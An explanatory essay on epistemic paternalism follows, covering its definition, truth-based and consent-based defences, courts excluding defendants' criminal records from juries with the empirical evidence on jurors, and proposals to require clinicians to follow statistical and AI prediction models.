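# Epistemic paternalism: justifying interference by its gain in true belief or by the consent people would give

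## What epistemic paternalism is and the two ways of defending it

Paternalism is interference with people's choices, without their consent, for their own good. Seat-belt laws are the standard example, because they require drivers who would rather not wear a belt to wear one for their own safety. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an act is paternalistic if it limits someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will leave that person better off.

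Epistemic paternalism follows the same pattern but concerns beliefs rather than conduct ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and belief). Someone interferes with other people's inquiry, without their consent, so that they end up with better beliefs. The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson, in *Epistemic Paternalism, Epistemic Permissivism, and Standpoint Epistemology*, gives the example of a professor who leaves an argument for moral relativism out of a course, knowing that many of the students already lean toward relativism and that the argument would only reinforce this.

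Only the aim of improving someone's beliefs distinguishes epistemic paternalism from ordinary paternalism. As the philosopher Emma Bullock observes in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, ordinary paternalists can use every method of interfering with inquiry too. The encyclopedia mentions a physician who tells a woman that her husband, whose car went off a bridge into the water, died instantly, when he actually died a ghastly death. The physician has interfered with her beliefs for her sake, but this is ordinary paternalism, because the aim is to comfort her and her beliefs become less accurate.

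Philosophers sometimes use "epistemic paternalism" for the view that such interference can be right. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, warn against conflating description with advocacy. It is easier to argue about whether a practice is ever right after settling what the practice is.

### A definition in steps

Alvin Goldman, whose 1991 paper opened the philosophical debate, had in mind courts that keep relevant evidence from juries. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, takes a first definition from that work: withholding evidence from someone, without their consent, to make it more likely that they believe truths or avoid errors. Jackson finds this too narrow in two ways. It assumes that only truth makes beliefs better, but an interferer might also hope to give people knowledge, or better reasons for what they already think. A second definition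 therefore replaces the last clause with "for their own epistemic good". The first definition also covers only withholding evidence, though there are many other ways to interfere.

One way to interfere is to tell people things they did not want to hear. A friend who reveals the ending of a film gives the viewer an unwanted true belief, and a doctor may do the same to a patient who would rather not know a diagnosis. Another way is to change how people weigh evidence they already have. A lecturer who presents two theories and then dwells on the value of simplicity, leaving out the value of explanatory power, steers the class towards the simpler theory without hiding any evidence about either. Changing the order of evidence can also influence people, because they often draw different conclusions from the same evidence when they receive it in a different order.

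Deception and pressure are also forms of interference. A physics teacher may present Newton's mechanics as the complete account of motion so that students will later find quantum mechanics easier to learn. Threats work less directly because nobody can adopt a belief on command, but a threatened person can read the recommended literature or, in Bullock's example, take a pill guaranteed to produce the belief.

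To cover all this, Jackson's third definition refers to *interfering with someone's inquiry*, where inquiry includes gathering evidence and forming beliefs from it. Interfering here means limiting a person's freedom to gather, receive or weigh information as they see fit.

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who wrote a book-length defence of epistemic paternalism, and Bullock, one of its few outright critics, both ask whether the interferer *consulted* the person, rather than whether the person consented. Jackson thinks consulting someone is not enough to avoid paternalism. Suppose a teacher asks a student whether she would mind a certain interference, the student says that she would, and the teacher goes ahead. The teacher has consulted her but is still acting paternalistically. Michel Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, reads the consultation condition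 more generously, so that it is met when the interferer acts irrespective of what the person thinks, either by never asking or by disregarding the answer. That reading covers Jackson's case, but it stretches "consult" well beyond its ordinary meaning, and "without consent" is plainer.

"Without consent" also covers more than "against someone's will", because a person who never learns of an interference has neither agreed nor refused. If the person consented beforehand, the act is not epistemic paternalism. Bernal and Axtell describe scientists who adopt a blinded design for an experiment as consenting to their own ignorance, since they agree to go without information that might bias them. They say the same of citizens who take on the role of juror, though this is less obvious because a jury summons is hard to refuse.

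Jackson then tests the third definition on a harmless case. A philosopher writes a book about the mind, a professor assigns it, and students who never agreed to its being written learn a great deal and change their views. All three conditions seem to hold, yet the author has done nothing paternalistic. Requiring the interference to be *intentional* helps a little, and the definition needs that requirement anyway, because people constantly withhold information from others simply by not mentioning it. But the author did intend to improve somebody's beliefs, and paternalism doesn't need a particular target. A government that walls off a dangerous stretch of a mountain path is paternalistic towards hikers it has never heard of. Perhaps the students do consent, by enrolling in the course or picking up the book, in which case the relevant consent is to reading the book rather than to its existence.

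Jackson also suggests that the interference must be *significant*. Interference comes in degrees. A neighbour who talks too much about his job interferes slightly, and a friend who presses a pamphlet on someone interferes slightly more. Presenting some facts while deliberately leaving out others is more serious, and lying, brainwashing and threats are the most serious. With both additions, epistemic paternalism is intentionally and significantly interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for the good of their own beliefs.

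Jackson admits that nobody has said exactly how much interference counts as "significant". This is a problem because a defender who dislikes the label "paternalistic" can always reply that the interference was too slight to deserve it. The ordering of evidence is an awkward case, since whoever presents evidence has to present some of it first, just as a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. Jackson counts choosing the most helpful order among the rare interferences that are easy to justify.

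The last clause, "for the good of their own beliefs", describes the interferer's purpose, not the result. Croce explains that a failed attempt is still epistemic paternalism, though the failure may make it unjustified. The interferer may also have other motives. Regulators who ban false advertising want to keep buyers from believing untruths, but largely because those beliefs affect what people buy. Jackson argues that if only purely epistemic motives count, hardly any real cases remain, apart from ones like a philosophy teacher trying to get students to understand an abstract dispute. But counting mixed motives makes it harder to say why epistemic paternalism deserves separate treatment from ordinary paternalism.

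Jackson provisionally excludes acts whose main motive is something other than improving people's beliefs. Ahlstrom-Vij's definition requires only that better beliefs be among the aims. This seems more useful, because courts, hospitals and regulators seldom pursue true belief for its own sake, and a theory that excluded them would cover few cases. The drawback is that nearly every example also involves moral and practical stakes.

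### What makes a belief better

Belief is seldom all or nothing. Philosophers call a person's confidence in a claim their *credence*, measured from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone with a credence of 0.6 that a medicine works thinks it somewhat more likely than not. Moving to 0.9 makes that person more accurate if the medicine works and less accurate if it does not. An interference can therefore improve someone's beliefs without changing which answer they think more likely.

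*Veritism* is the view that true belief and the avoidance of error are the only things of basic value in inquiry. On this view, good evidence and careful reasoning matter because they tend to lead to the truth. Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij both measure the benefits of interference by how well it promotes true belief and prevents error.

Veritism has an old difficulty, which Guy Axtell, in *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue*, traces to the philosopher William James. "Believe truth" and "shun error" are different instructions. Someone who believes whatever anyone says will gain many true beliefs but also many false ones, and could avoid the false ones by believing almost nothing, but would then miss the truths. Veritism does not by itself determine how to weigh gaining truths against avoiding errors, so two veritists could agree on every effect of a lecture that makes students more sceptical and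 still disagree about whether the students are better off.

Other philosophers deny that truth is the only basic good. Jackson notes that a false belief resting on good evidence seems better than a false belief resting on none. Croce describes a teacher who holds back the tools for solving a geometry problem so that a student will develop analytical skill. The student may have fewer true beliefs about geometry at first but become a better reasoner. The definition of epistemic paternalism does not settle this dispute, but anyone who defends an interference by its benefits has to say which goods count as benefits.

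### The two defences

Both defences have earlier versions in the debate over seat-belt laws. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, approves of a seat-belt law if it does more good than harm. A contractualist, who judges acts by what people would agree to, approves of the law if drivers would accept it with suitable knowledge and motivation. For instance, they might need to know how readily people give up a later benefit for a present one. The contractualist can also count the lives saved, but as a reason for drivers to agree to the law.

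According to the *truth-based defence*, interfering with someone's inquiry is justified when it reliably makes that person's beliefs more accurate. Its defenders must show that the interference has this effect, and good intentions are not enough. Bullock imagines someone who thinks that a malevolent force reverses whatever he tells people. He tells a woman that smoking is not bad for her health, expecting her to come away believing that it is. He fits the definition of an epistemic paternalist because he is trying to improve her beliefs, but he is not justified because he has no good reason to expect that he will succeed. Ahlstrom-Vij makes a specific proposal about how much evidence a would-be interferer needs.

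According to the *consent-based defence*, interference is justified when the person would agree to it, or does endorse it on reflection. *Hypothetical consent* is agreement that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. *Reflective consent* is agreement that a real person gives after considering an interference and the reasons for it. The defence cannot rely on ordinary consent given in advance, because the interference would then not be paternalistic. With hypothetical consent, it is puzzling why an agreement that nobody made should permit anything, and much depends on who states the conditions.

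The two questions can have different answers. The viewer who hears the film's ending gains a true belief but would not have agreed to be told. People might also accept an interference because it seemed worth trying, then find that it did not make their beliefs more accurate.

### Two senses of "justified"

An interference is *epistemically* justified when, on balance, it promotes true belief or whatever else makes beliefs better. This sense of "justified" applies to practices and differs from the more familiar one, in which evidence justifies a person's belief. An interference is justified *all things considered* when it is still right after all relevant reasons are weighed, including moral and practical ones.

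Bullock quotes a case that Ahlstrom-Vij himself describes, in which a government has complete control over the news media, the schools and its own agencies. It requires everyone to use the most reliable scientific methods in nearly every part of life, and it removes misleading information from public view. The citizens' beliefs might improve enormously, so the arrangement could pass the epistemic test, but there would still be very strong reasons against letting any government hold such power.

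Some apparent opponents therefore do not contradict each other. Goldman argued that epistemic paternalism can be epistemically justified, while Bullock argues that it is morally unjustified, and Jackson points out that Bullock's argument may not refute Goldman's. The truth-based defence so far lacks a premise showing that anyone should interfere. Ahlstrom-Vij supplies one by requiring that moral and practical reasons favour the interference or at least do not oppose it. Several philosophers, including Richard Feldman, hold that there are no epistemic reasons for action. If they are right, a gain in accuracy counts towards a decision only if it matters morally or practically.

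Most writers on ordinary paternalism presume against interference and ask the paternalist to justify it. Jackson notes that the literature on epistemic paternalism consists mostly of arguments in its favour, and leaves open whether the same presumption applies. The example of the all-controlling government suggests that it does, at least where the interferer is powerful and people cannot easily get information elsewhere.

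Asking whether people would consent to interference brings in more considerations than asking whether it would make their beliefs more accurate. Someone deciding whether to agree can weigh the gain in accuracy against the loss of freedom, the indignity and the chance that the interferer is mistaken, so a well-founded "yes" already answers many of the objections that a gain in accuracy leaves open. But it does not account for the interests of everyone affected. A defendant, for example, has an interest in what the jurors hear, whatever the jurors would have agreed to.

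## Keeping evidence from a jury

Goldman's 1991 paper, *Epistemic Paternalism: Communication Control in Law and Society*, starts from the requirement of total evidence, the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. A closely related principle is that they should gather any further evidence they can get with negligible effort or expense. Goldman then considers someone who controls what evidence another person receives. He states the rule that seems to follow if more evidence is better for the recipient: from a purely epistemic point of view, the controller should make available all the relevant evidence they can supply with negligible effort or expense.

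American courts routinely break this rule. Several of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, let judges keep relevant evidence from jurors. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude evidence if the risk that it will prejudice, confuse or mislead the jury substantially outweighs its probative value, which is how much it helps to establish the facts. Rule 404 stops prosecutors from using a defendant's earlier crimes to argue that he is the sort of person who would have committed this one. Other rules exclude much hearsay, where a witness reports what somebody else said outside the courtroom.

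Courts sometimes exclude evidence for reasons unrelated to jurors' beliefs, such as discouraging illegal police searches. Goldman sets such reasons aside and concentrates on evidence that the framers of the rules thought would mislead jurors. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard 2013) quotes a passage in which Goldman compares the framers to parents who keep dangerous toys from children, and says they protect jurors from their own "folly". The legal scholar Dufraimont (2008) calls it counterintuitive to seek the truth by restricting what fact-finders learn, and traces the orthodox explanation to distrust of juries. According to that explanation, jurors have no training in weighing evidence, so judges have to control what reaches them.

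Goldman uses the legal scholar Richard Lempert's reconstruction of the rules to show how withholding a relevant truth could bring someone closer to the truth. Evidence bears on guilt if it is more or less likely to turn up when the defendant is guilty than when the defendant is innocent. Suppose an item is twice as likely to turn up if the defendant is guilty, and a juror starts at even odds. The item should move her to odds of two to one, a credence in guilt of about 0.67. If it impresses her so much that she treats it as ten times as likely, she ends at ten to one, a credence of about 0.91. Had she never heard it, she would have stayed at 0.5, which is closer than 0.91 to the correct 0.67.

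A juror who weighed every item of evidence correctly could expect more evidence to make her more accurate on average. Excluding evidence can therefore improve accuracy only where jurors weigh evidence badly, so Goldman's argument depends on a psychological claim that philosophers can't establish without empirical research.

### Classrooms, advertisements and news

Goldman finds the same pattern outside the courts. Health teachers do not give drug pushers equal time, and science teachers leave out creationism, though Goldman admits that the constitutional dispute over religion in American public schools complicates that example. Regulators forbid false advertising because shoppers have little chance of checking the claims. Editors choose which events to report and how. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* (Joly Chock and Matheson 2020) explains that, in Goldman's terms,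 a "communication controller" puts their own judgment in place of the audience's to improve what the audience believes. Goldman considers some control of this kind necessary because people depend on one another for so much of what they believe.

Some of these examples conflict with the rule about sharing evidence more than others. A judge who excludes a criminal record withholds true information, while a regulator who stops a false advertisement only removes a false claim. Teachers and editors have to leave something out because lessons and newspapers have limited room, and a dissatisfied reader can buy another newspaper. Jurors can't look elsewhere for what was left out, because judges forbid them to research the case on their own.

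### Who may control the evidence

Goldman requires the controller to be an expert. In a courtroom, the controller needs two kinds of expertise, because Broughton and Leiter (2021) point out in *The naturalized epistemology approach to evidence* that an exclusion rule usually rests on one claim about how much the evidence is worth and another about how much jurors will think it is worth. Scientists can measure the error rate of bite-mark analysis without studying jurors, but predicting how much weight jurors will give a bite mark requires psychology.

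Legal training gives judges little of either, and they seldom find out afterwards whether a defendant was guilty, so experience on the bench corrects few of their mistakes. Some American courts, for example, have insisted that ordinary jurors already understand what makes eyewitnesses reliable. Broughton and Leiter report that when Benton and colleagues put 30 statements on the subject to people eligible for jury service, the answers generally matched those of research psychologists on only four. The people who write the rules are controllers too. *Keeping Evidence Real* (Bernstein and Simon-Kerr, 2026) describes wide agreement among commentators that many of the rules fail to help jurors or actively thwart them. Withholding evidence may also damage jurors' beliefs about something else, even when the controller is right about the question before the jury.

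Even an expert might have no right to interfere. In 1972 the philosopher Thomas Scanlon argued that autonomous people regard themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action. He thought such people could not give a government authority to suppress speech merely because listeners might come to believe something false. His argument resembles the consent-based defence, since it depends on what powers people could accept while still thinking of themselves as autonomous.

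Goldman disagreed with Scanlon but accepted limits that answer some of the worry. According to Bernal and Axtell, he acknowledged that legitimacy depends on the controller's status and power, the extent of the control, and the rights of citizens. By these standards, a judge who excludes one conviction from one trial has a far stronger claim to legitimacy than a ministry that decides what everyone may read. Ahlstrom-Vij goes further and denies that Scanlon's concepts pick out the objectionable cases. Scanlon had in mind governments that stop citizens from expressing themselves, whereas an exclusion rule is meant to make it easier for people to form well-informed beliefs. Scanlon later thought his principle was too strong, partly because it seemed to forbid laws against deceptive advertising.

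These replies do not fully answer the objection (Bullock later argued generally against epistemic paternalism from a related idea of sovereignty). A juror who learns after the trial that the judge hid a conviction from her may feel that the court treated her as a child, even if the verdict was good. But someone who wants to reach the right verdict, and who knows that people tend to misjudge criminal records, might well agree in advance not to see them, though she would lose her reason for agreeing if excluding them did not help.

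### Putting numbers on the gain

Goldman measures success in inquiry by *veritistic value*, the credence a person gives to the true answer. A juror with a credence of 0.8 in guilt scores 0.8 if the defendant is guilty and 0.2 if innocent. The value of a practice, such as excluding criminal records, is the average score across the cases where judges would apply it.

In an invented example, a hundred defendants with criminal records stand trial. If jurors do not hear about the records, their average credence in guilt is 0.80 for the guilty defendants and 0.30 for the innocent ones. If they do, the averages are 0.88 and 0.55. Hearing about the records therefore brings jurors 0.08 closer to the truth about guilty defendants on average, but takes them 0.25 further from it about innocent ones, as their average credence in innocence falls from 0.70 to 0.45.

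| Guilty defendants out of 100 | Average accuracy without the record | Average accuracy with the record |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.78 | 0.794 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.665 |

In the first row, accuracy without the record is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.78, and with the record it is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.794. The two policies are equally accurate when the innocent share times 0.25 equals the guilty share times 0.08, which happens when 0.08 ÷ 0.33, or about 24 percent, of defendants are innocent. Excluding the record produces more accurate beliefs only when the innocent share is higher than that. Under the truth-based defence, the judge should therefore still reveal the record to these jurors, who overreact badly to it, as long as prosecutors charge the right person more than about 76 percent of the time.

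Few supporters of exclusion would change their minds on learning that only 20 percent of defendants were innocent. Many people think it much worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, which is a standard reason for demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose a judge counts accuracy lost on an innocent defendant as *w* times as important as accuracy gained on a guilty one. If 80 of 100 defendants are guilty, exclusion is better under this weighting when *w* exceeds 1.28. If 95 are guilty, *w* must exceed about 6.

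The rule may therefore exist partly to spare the innocent. That is a respectable reason, but the truth-based defence requires the rule to make jurors' beliefs more accurate. Nunn (2024) finds the same uncertainty about purpose throughout evidence law, where accuracy, legitimacy and efficiency often conflict and the Federal Rules do not rank them.

Average credence is also only part of what matters in a trial. A juror votes to convict when her credence in guilt passes some threshold. If the average rises from 0.30 to 0.55, her credence could pass that threshold for many innocent defendants or for hardly any, depending on how it varies from case to case.

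### What jurors do with a criminal record

Much of the evidence that jurors overreact to criminal records comes from mock trials. Researchers typically give two groups the same account of a case, tell only one group about the defendant's earlier convictions, instruct that group to disregard them, and compare the verdicts. *The Devastating Impact of Prior Crimes Evidence and Other Myths* (2011), by the philosopher Larry Laudan and the evidence scholar Ronald Allen, reviews these experiments and finds conflicting results. The largest effect it reports comes from Hans and Doob's experiment, in which 40 percent of the mock jurors who knew of the record voted to convict, compared with none of the others. In Greene and Dodge's experiment, the conviction rates were 40 percent with knowledge of the record and 17 percent without it. Wissler and Saks found rates of 75 percent when the earlier crimes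 resembled the current charge, 52.5 percent when they did not, and 42.5 percent when jurors knew of no record. But Caretta and Moreland found no difference after the jurors had deliberated, and Thompson and colleagues found that jurors used inadmissible evidence about earlier crimes only when it favoured the defendant.

Laudan and Allen object, more basically, that experimenters usually choose cases with evenly balanced evidence, in which one more eyewitness would also turn many acquittals into convictions. A changed verdict shows that jurors gave the record some weight, but not that they gave it too much. It does show that they ignored the instruction to disregard the record, and Broughton and Leiter likewise cite substantial experimental evidence that such instructions have little effect.

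A separate worry is that mock jurors may not behave like real ones, but this is probably a smaller problem than critics suppose. Broughton and Leiter describe Bornstein's review of 26 experiments that compared students with more representative jurors. The two groups differed in their verdicts in five of the experiments, and in only two did they respond differently to whatever the researchers were varying. However, mock jurors' verdicts have no consequences for a real defendant, and the few studies of whether this matters have had conflicting results.

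Research on eyewitnesses comes closer to what Goldman needs, because the experimenters know the truth. Lindsay and colleagues staged crimes, asked witnesses to identify the culprit, and had mock jurors watch the witnesses being cross-examined. Under the worst viewing conditions, 33 percent of the witnesses were right, but jurors believed witnesses 62 percent of the time. Because the experiment measured how much jurors overrate this kind of evidence, it gives judges some reason to exclude the weakest identifications. Judges could also explain the problem to jurors instead of hiding the evidence. Expert testimony about eyewitnesses has more often made jurors sceptical of all eyewitnesses than helped them tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, though Broughton and Leiter point to recent experiments in which a structured teaching aid did better.

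#### Records that juries never hear about

Findings about criminal records are different in real trials. Laudan and Allen rely mainly on a National Center for State Courts study of 358 felony trials in four American cities in 2000 and 2001. Juries convicted about 76 percent of defendants who had a record and 56 percent of those who had none. Whether the jury knew about the record made almost no difference to the conviction rate.

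| Defendants with a record | Conviction rate, jury knew of the record | Conviction rate, jury did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Testified | 77.8% | 76.6% |
| Did not testify | 72.7% | 71.4% |

Laudan and Allen suspect that jurors work out for themselves who has a record. A defendant with a clean past can say so, call character witnesses and take the stand, so jurors may assume that a defendant who does none of these things has a record. If so, that assumption should also hurt defendants with no record who stay silent, and juries did convict 70 percent of them, against 41 percent of those who testified. Jurors then take a record into account even when it is excluded, and exclusion only prevents them from learning whether the earlier crime was a burglary last year or a bar fight two decades ago. The defendants who clearly benefit are those whose records are worse than jurors imagine.

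An experiment by Sally Lloyd-Bostock with more than 200 mock jurors fits part of this account. About 22 percent voted to convict when they heard nothing about a record, about 23 percent when they heard of a recent conviction for a similar crime, and only about 3 percent when they heard of a conviction for a different kind of crime. Jurors who hear nothing may assume the worst, but that does not easily explain why almost 17 percent voted to convict when they learned that the defendant had no convictions. Laudan and Allen suggest that the wording made jurors suspicious, and concede that this reply may be ad hoc.

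Another possible explanation for the trial data is that police and prosecutors work harder to build cases against people with records, so juries convict more of them on the strength of the other evidence. Laudan and Allen accept that this may be part of the explanation, and argue that excluding the record would be pointless in that case too, since revealing it would change few verdicts.

The data don't justify this much confidence in the conclusion. Only 74 of the trials in one analysis involved a record that the jury knew about, and 15 of those ended in acquittal. That 20 percent acquittal rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which could hide a substantial effect. Laudan and Allen also cite the older Chicago Jury Project, which covered 3,576 trials and found conviction rates of 75 percent with a record and 58 percent without. But, as they mention in a note,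 the project counted defendants as having no record if they testified or had kept the record from the jury, so those figures cannot show that unknown records lead to convictions.

Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans analysed the same four-city trials but found that a known record can significantly raise the odds of conviction in marginal cases, as Colb (2009) reports in *The Costs of Testifying in One's Own Defense*. Both findings could be true if most trials are not close, because an effect confined to the close ones would barely show in the overall rates. But the close cases may matter most to anyone worried about innocent defendants. *Prior Convictions at Criminal Trials* (2009), another commentary on the study, adds that the record did not affect how credible jurors found the defendant. That is awkward for the courts, which commonly admit records on the ground that they help jurors judge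 credibility.

American law only partly excludes a defendant's earlier convictions, which may be worse for innocent people than either a full ban or full disclosure. According to *Reforming Prior Conviction Impeachment* (2023), a report by NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, all but three states routinely let prosecutors use earlier convictions to attack the credibility of a defendant who testifies. Many defendants therefore stay silent. In *The Dilemma of the Criminal Defendant with a Prior Record*, Blume found that among people later exonerated by DNA evidence, 91 percent of those with records had declined to testify, compared with 55 percent of defendants with records in a four-county sample. But Bellin concludes in *The Silence Penalty* that jurors punish silence about as heavily as a criminal record. The paper draws on data from real trials and on experiments, including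 a new one with 400 mock jurors.

#### Would disclosure make verdicts more accurate?

Laudan and Allen think that telling jurors about a defendant's past convictions would probably make verdicts more accurate. Courts allow a defendant to present evidence of good character, including the absence of convictions, because it makes guilt less likely. The overall probability of guilt is an average over people of good and bad character, so if good character puts someone below that average, bad character must put someone above it, and courts cannot consistently call it irrelevant. Disclosure would also let defence lawyers argue openly that an old or minor conviction means little, which they cannot do when the jury isn't told about it. *Minimal Rationality and The Law of Evidence* lends some support to this, since it attributes accurate fact-finding mostly to the adversarial process rather than to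 evidence law.

It is harder to settle how much a criminal record proves than whether it proves anything. Broughton and Leiter are more sympathetic to exclusion, because psychologists have found that character traits are poor predictors of behaviour on a single occasion, and a trial is about a single occasion. Laudan and Allen cite figures for American prisoners released in 1994. Within three years, police had rearrested 13 percent of the robbers for robbery and 23 percent of the burglars for burglary. Those rates are surely far above the public's, but jurors are not comparing the defendant with the public. Police often look for suspects among people with records, and when they have done so, a juror who treats the record as fresh evidence may be counting it twice.

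As Laudan and Allen acknowledge, nobody knows which defendants in these trials were guilty, so the conviction rates cannot measure accuracy, but they allow a rough estimate of the share who were innocent. Juries convicted about 76 of every 100 defendants with records. Laudan and Allen know of no exoneration study that puts wrongful convictions above 5 percent, which would make at most four of the 76 innocent. Any number of the 24 acquitted defendants may have been innocent, so the innocent share could be as high as 28 percent. But it would exceed the 24 percent threshold in the invented example only if more than 20 of the 24 were innocent, which seems unlikely because the standard of proof leads juries to acquit many guilty people too. If real jurors reacted to records as the invented ones do, disclosure would probably be better on grounds of truth alone.

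Jurors may also use a defendant's record in a way that Goldman's measure does not capture. Laudan and Allen suggest that some jurors demand less proof against a repeat offender because they think it more dangerous to release one by mistake. Such a juror could have the right credence in guilt and still convict on less proof than the law requires. Hiding the record from her would protect the standard of proof without improving her beliefs about the crime.

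### Whose beliefs, and for whose good

Accurate verdicts chiefly benefit defendants rather than jurors, as Pritchard notes and Goldman recognised. That makes the jury an awkward example for Jackson's dilemma about motives. Judges care about what jurors believe largely because they want courts to free the innocent and convict the guilty. If jurors with false beliefs somehow did this better, a judge would have little wish to correct them. So if epistemic paternalism requires purely epistemic motives, the example that began the debate hardly qualifies. Goldman's other examples have the same problem. Schools, for instance, keep drug pushers out of health classes mainly so that pupils will not take drugs.

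If mixed motives are allowed, keeping evidence from a jury can again count as epistemic paternalism. But a judge who hides a past conviction partly to improve jurors' beliefs and mostly to prevent an injustice seems to need the same justification as any other official who interferes with people for good ends. Jackson mentions two possible compromises. The wish to improve beliefs might have to outweigh the interferer's other reasons, or be strong enough to motivate the interference by itself. A judge who would tolerate false beliefs for the sake of just verdicts probably fails both tests.

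The dilemma weakens Goldman's choice of example more than his argument. He asked whether keeping evidence from people can lead them to truer beliefs, and the answer does not depend on why anyone withholds it. But the reason does matter for deciding whose consent to seek. Under Rule 404, a defendant may introduce evidence of good character, and prosecutors may then reply with evidence of bad character they could not otherwise have used. Defendants can thus give up the protection if they think it worth the risk, but jurors cannot, even if they are sure they would weigh a criminal record fairly.

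## Requiring doctors to use prediction models

A doctor making a diagnosis, much like a juror, must combine several pieces of evidence into one judgement. A statistical prediction model can do this instead. It takes a few facts about a patient, weighs them in the same way every time, and returns a diagnosis or a probability. In *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013), Ahlstrom-Vij argues that because people overestimate their own reasoning, others may sometimes impose such aids on them. His medical example is a health authority that requires clinicians to use prediction models. He had worked it out in detail in his dissertation, *On Epistemic Agency* (Ahlstrom 2010), written under his earlier surname.

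### From bias to compulsion

The argument begins with bias, a systematic tendency to form inaccurate beliefs, which psychologists have found in most people who make judgements under uncertainty. Bias alone would not justify compulsion, because people who knew they were biased could choose to use a corrective aid or limit their own options in advance, as a dieter does by keeping no biscuits in the house.

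According to the next premise, doctors mostly don't use prediction models because they overrate their own judgement. The psychologist Emily Pronin found that people readily notice bias in others, and even exaggerate it, but tend to miss their own. A doctor may therefore see why her colleagues should use a model but not why she should. If she does use it, she will probably overrule it too often. Ahlstrom-Vij calls this *defection* and explains it with an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. Suppose a model reliably predicts whether someone will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who learns that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. But people think they have found such exceptions far more often than they actually have.

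Ahlstrom-Vij (2019), in *Esoteric Reliabilism*, borrows a laboratory example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. A light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75 percent of the time. Humans also try to predict the red flashes, and guess green about 75 percent of the time. If their guesses are unrelated to the actual sequence, they are right 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

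Some evidence suggests that overconfidence causes people to defect from prediction models. Whitecotton found that the more confident professional financial analysts were, the more they departed from a reliable forecasting model, though this is only a correlation. Winston Sieck and Hal Arkes then used feedback to reduce people's overconfidence, which led them to rely more on a model and make better judgements.

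That experiment also suggests feedback as a gentler remedy than compulsion, but the feedback was laborious. After making their judgements, people had to say how well their confidence matched their accuracy, compare their answers with graphs of the real match, and answer questions about what the graphs meant. In other studies, neither rewards for accuracy nor appeals to people's motivation helped much. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks such feedback is impractical outside the laboratory, where records of people's past judgements seldom exist. He concludes that the most promising course is to require people to use the model. If people care about accuracy and a method has proved better than current practice, that is a reason to mandate it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

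Ahlstrom's dissertation gives an example of doctors neglecting a prediction model. Emergency doctors can use the Ottawa ankle rule to decide, from the answers to at most three questions, whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray. The rule misses very few fractures and can reduce ankle X-rays by up to 36 percent. Graham and colleagues reported in 2001 that 96 percent of American emergency physicians knew the rule, but 67 percent used it only sometimes or never. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because a doctor who ignores the rule and X-rays every ankle will still find the fractures. She wastes time and money but doesn't form worse beliefs. She may also ignore the rule because she fears a lawsuit, not because she is overconfident.

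The effect of a mandate also depends on what it requires. If doctors only have to run the model and read the result, they can still overrule it, and the problem of defection returns. If they have to act on the result, they can't defect, but they may still privately think it wrong, so the mandate would improve treatment more reliably than it improved anyone's beliefs. Croce describes this stricter version, which forces clinicians to base their diagnoses on the model's results, and the argument from overconfidence seems to depend on it.

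### Formulas against clinical judgement

Psychologists have been comparing clinicians with formulas since the 1950s. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 comparisons and found that formulas were almost always at least as accurate as human judgement. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Robyn Dawes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2002 from nearly 100 comparisons in the social sciences. Formulas have also predicted reoffending better than criminologists and bad loans better than bank officers.

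The results are impressively consistent, but "as accurate or more so" covers both formulas that clearly beat clinicians and formulas that roughly match them. More than half of the studies that Grove and colleagues examined found no substantial advantage for the formula, and a mandate in those cases would restrict doctors without making them much more accurate. The reviews also compare formulas with clinicians who work without them, whereas hospitals now more often have to decide how free a doctor should be to reject an AI system's advice after seeing it.

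### What it costs to override the advice

Overriding a model improves accuracy only if doctors are right more often than the model in the cases where they override it. A doctor with some skill at spotting the model's mistakes can still lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 patients out of 100, and a doctor overrides it for 20 of them. If the model was wrong about 8 of those 20, she has chosen her cases quite well, because it erred in 40 percent of the cases she overrode and only 15 percent of the rest. But she has corrected 8 errors and introduced 12, so accuracy falls from 80 percent to 76.

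In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer. Their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments. They were right in 95.9 percent of the cases where they then accepted its recommendation and 31.7 percent of those where they rejected it. This gap may exaggerate the harm of rejecting the AI, because clinicians may have done so mostly in hard cases. The AI was wrong in at least 33 of the 104 cases where they rejected its recommendation but only 16 of the 395 where they accepted it, so they had some ability to detect its errors. Requiring them to follow the AI would have produced more correct diagnoses only if it was right in at least 34 of the 71 cases where they rejected its recommendation and gave a wrong answer.

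The most senior clinicians were the least willing to defer. Professors accepted the AI's recommendation in 65.8 percent of their disagreements with it, compared with 84.0 percent for senior residents and 79.7 percent for junior ones. When professors rejected the recommendation, they were right in 11 of 26 cases. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* is a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners in that study also disregarded correct AI indications, in nearly 16 percent of all cases, and experts were more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI was right. Ahlstrom-Vij's argument predicts this behaviour.

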